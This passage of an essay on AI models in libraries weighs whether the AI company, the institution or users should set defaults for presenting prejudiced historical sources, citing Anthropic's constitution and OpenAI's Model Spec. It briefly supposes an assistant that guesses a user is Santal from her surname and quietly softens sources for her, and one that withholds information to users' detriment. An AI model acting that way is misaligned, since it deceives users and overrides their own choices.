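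The constitution also doesn't fully settle what an operator may hide. Operators can restrict what Claude discusses, but they can't have it deceive users or withhold information in ways that damage users' interests. Suppose a library told Claude never to disparage the planters. On a cautious reading, leaving out the unpaid wages would damage the great-granddaughter's interests, but someone else could reply that she has lost only a detail of family history. Claude should at least tell her there is something it can't help with, so she can look elsewhere.

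More examples might resolve some of this, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. Models also don't always follow the rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues admit something similar about Claude. A library should therefore test its assistant on its own documents rather than rely on either text.

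### Who should set the default

The AI company is best placed to set minimum standards. It can train a model not to demean people or give poisonous advice, and every library that uses the model benefits. But it doesn't know who owned the Clayton newspaper. Both companies also count damage to their own reputations among the harms to avoid, which could push a model towards softening an ugly document even when a historian needs it intact. The company can also change its rules, as OpenAI did in October, and that might change a library's answers without the library deciding anything.

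The institution is the natural choice to set the default for how sources appear, because it knows its collection and its public, and its name is on the answer. It also has the technical means, since OpenAI's rules rank a developer's instructions above a user's, and Anthropic lets operators limit what users can change. The main danger is political pressure on the institution, as at the Smithsonian, which is a good reason for it to publish its instructions to the assistant.

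The library shouldn't decide alone how the assistant answers by default, because neither the library nor the AI company can speak for the Santals. Staff could first show draft answers to Santal readers and historians, and would probably learn more from their objections than from another round of automated tests.

Users know best why they are asking, but most probably won't change a setting, so the default will determine what they see. Letting an assistant guess their needs instead is also risky. The new Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant would be doing this if it inferred from a surname that a woman was Santal and quietly softened the letters for her, when she could ask for a gentler version herself.

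But if users can choose, some will choose answers that repeat prejudice without context. A user could ask for the voiced answer about the Santals, copy it and circulate it as the library's own account. A fluent modern summary adds the library's authority to Taylor's claim and drops the signs of his fear, so defenders of free choice can't justify it just by pointing out that adults can already read the scanned letters online without commentary.

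The library can answer most of this objection by letting users control how an answer is presented, but not whose view it states. Users could choose the length, the reading level, exact quotation or paraphrase, and whether to see a content warning. They couldn't tell the assistant to state a source's prejudice as the library's own view. The historian could still get every word of the note in quotation marks.

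A determined user can still paste the note into another chatbot and ask for a version without Taylor's name, but that version won't have the library's name on it. The library can't prevent such rewriting and probably shouldn't try, because the same freedom lets a scholar translate the note or a teacher simplify it.
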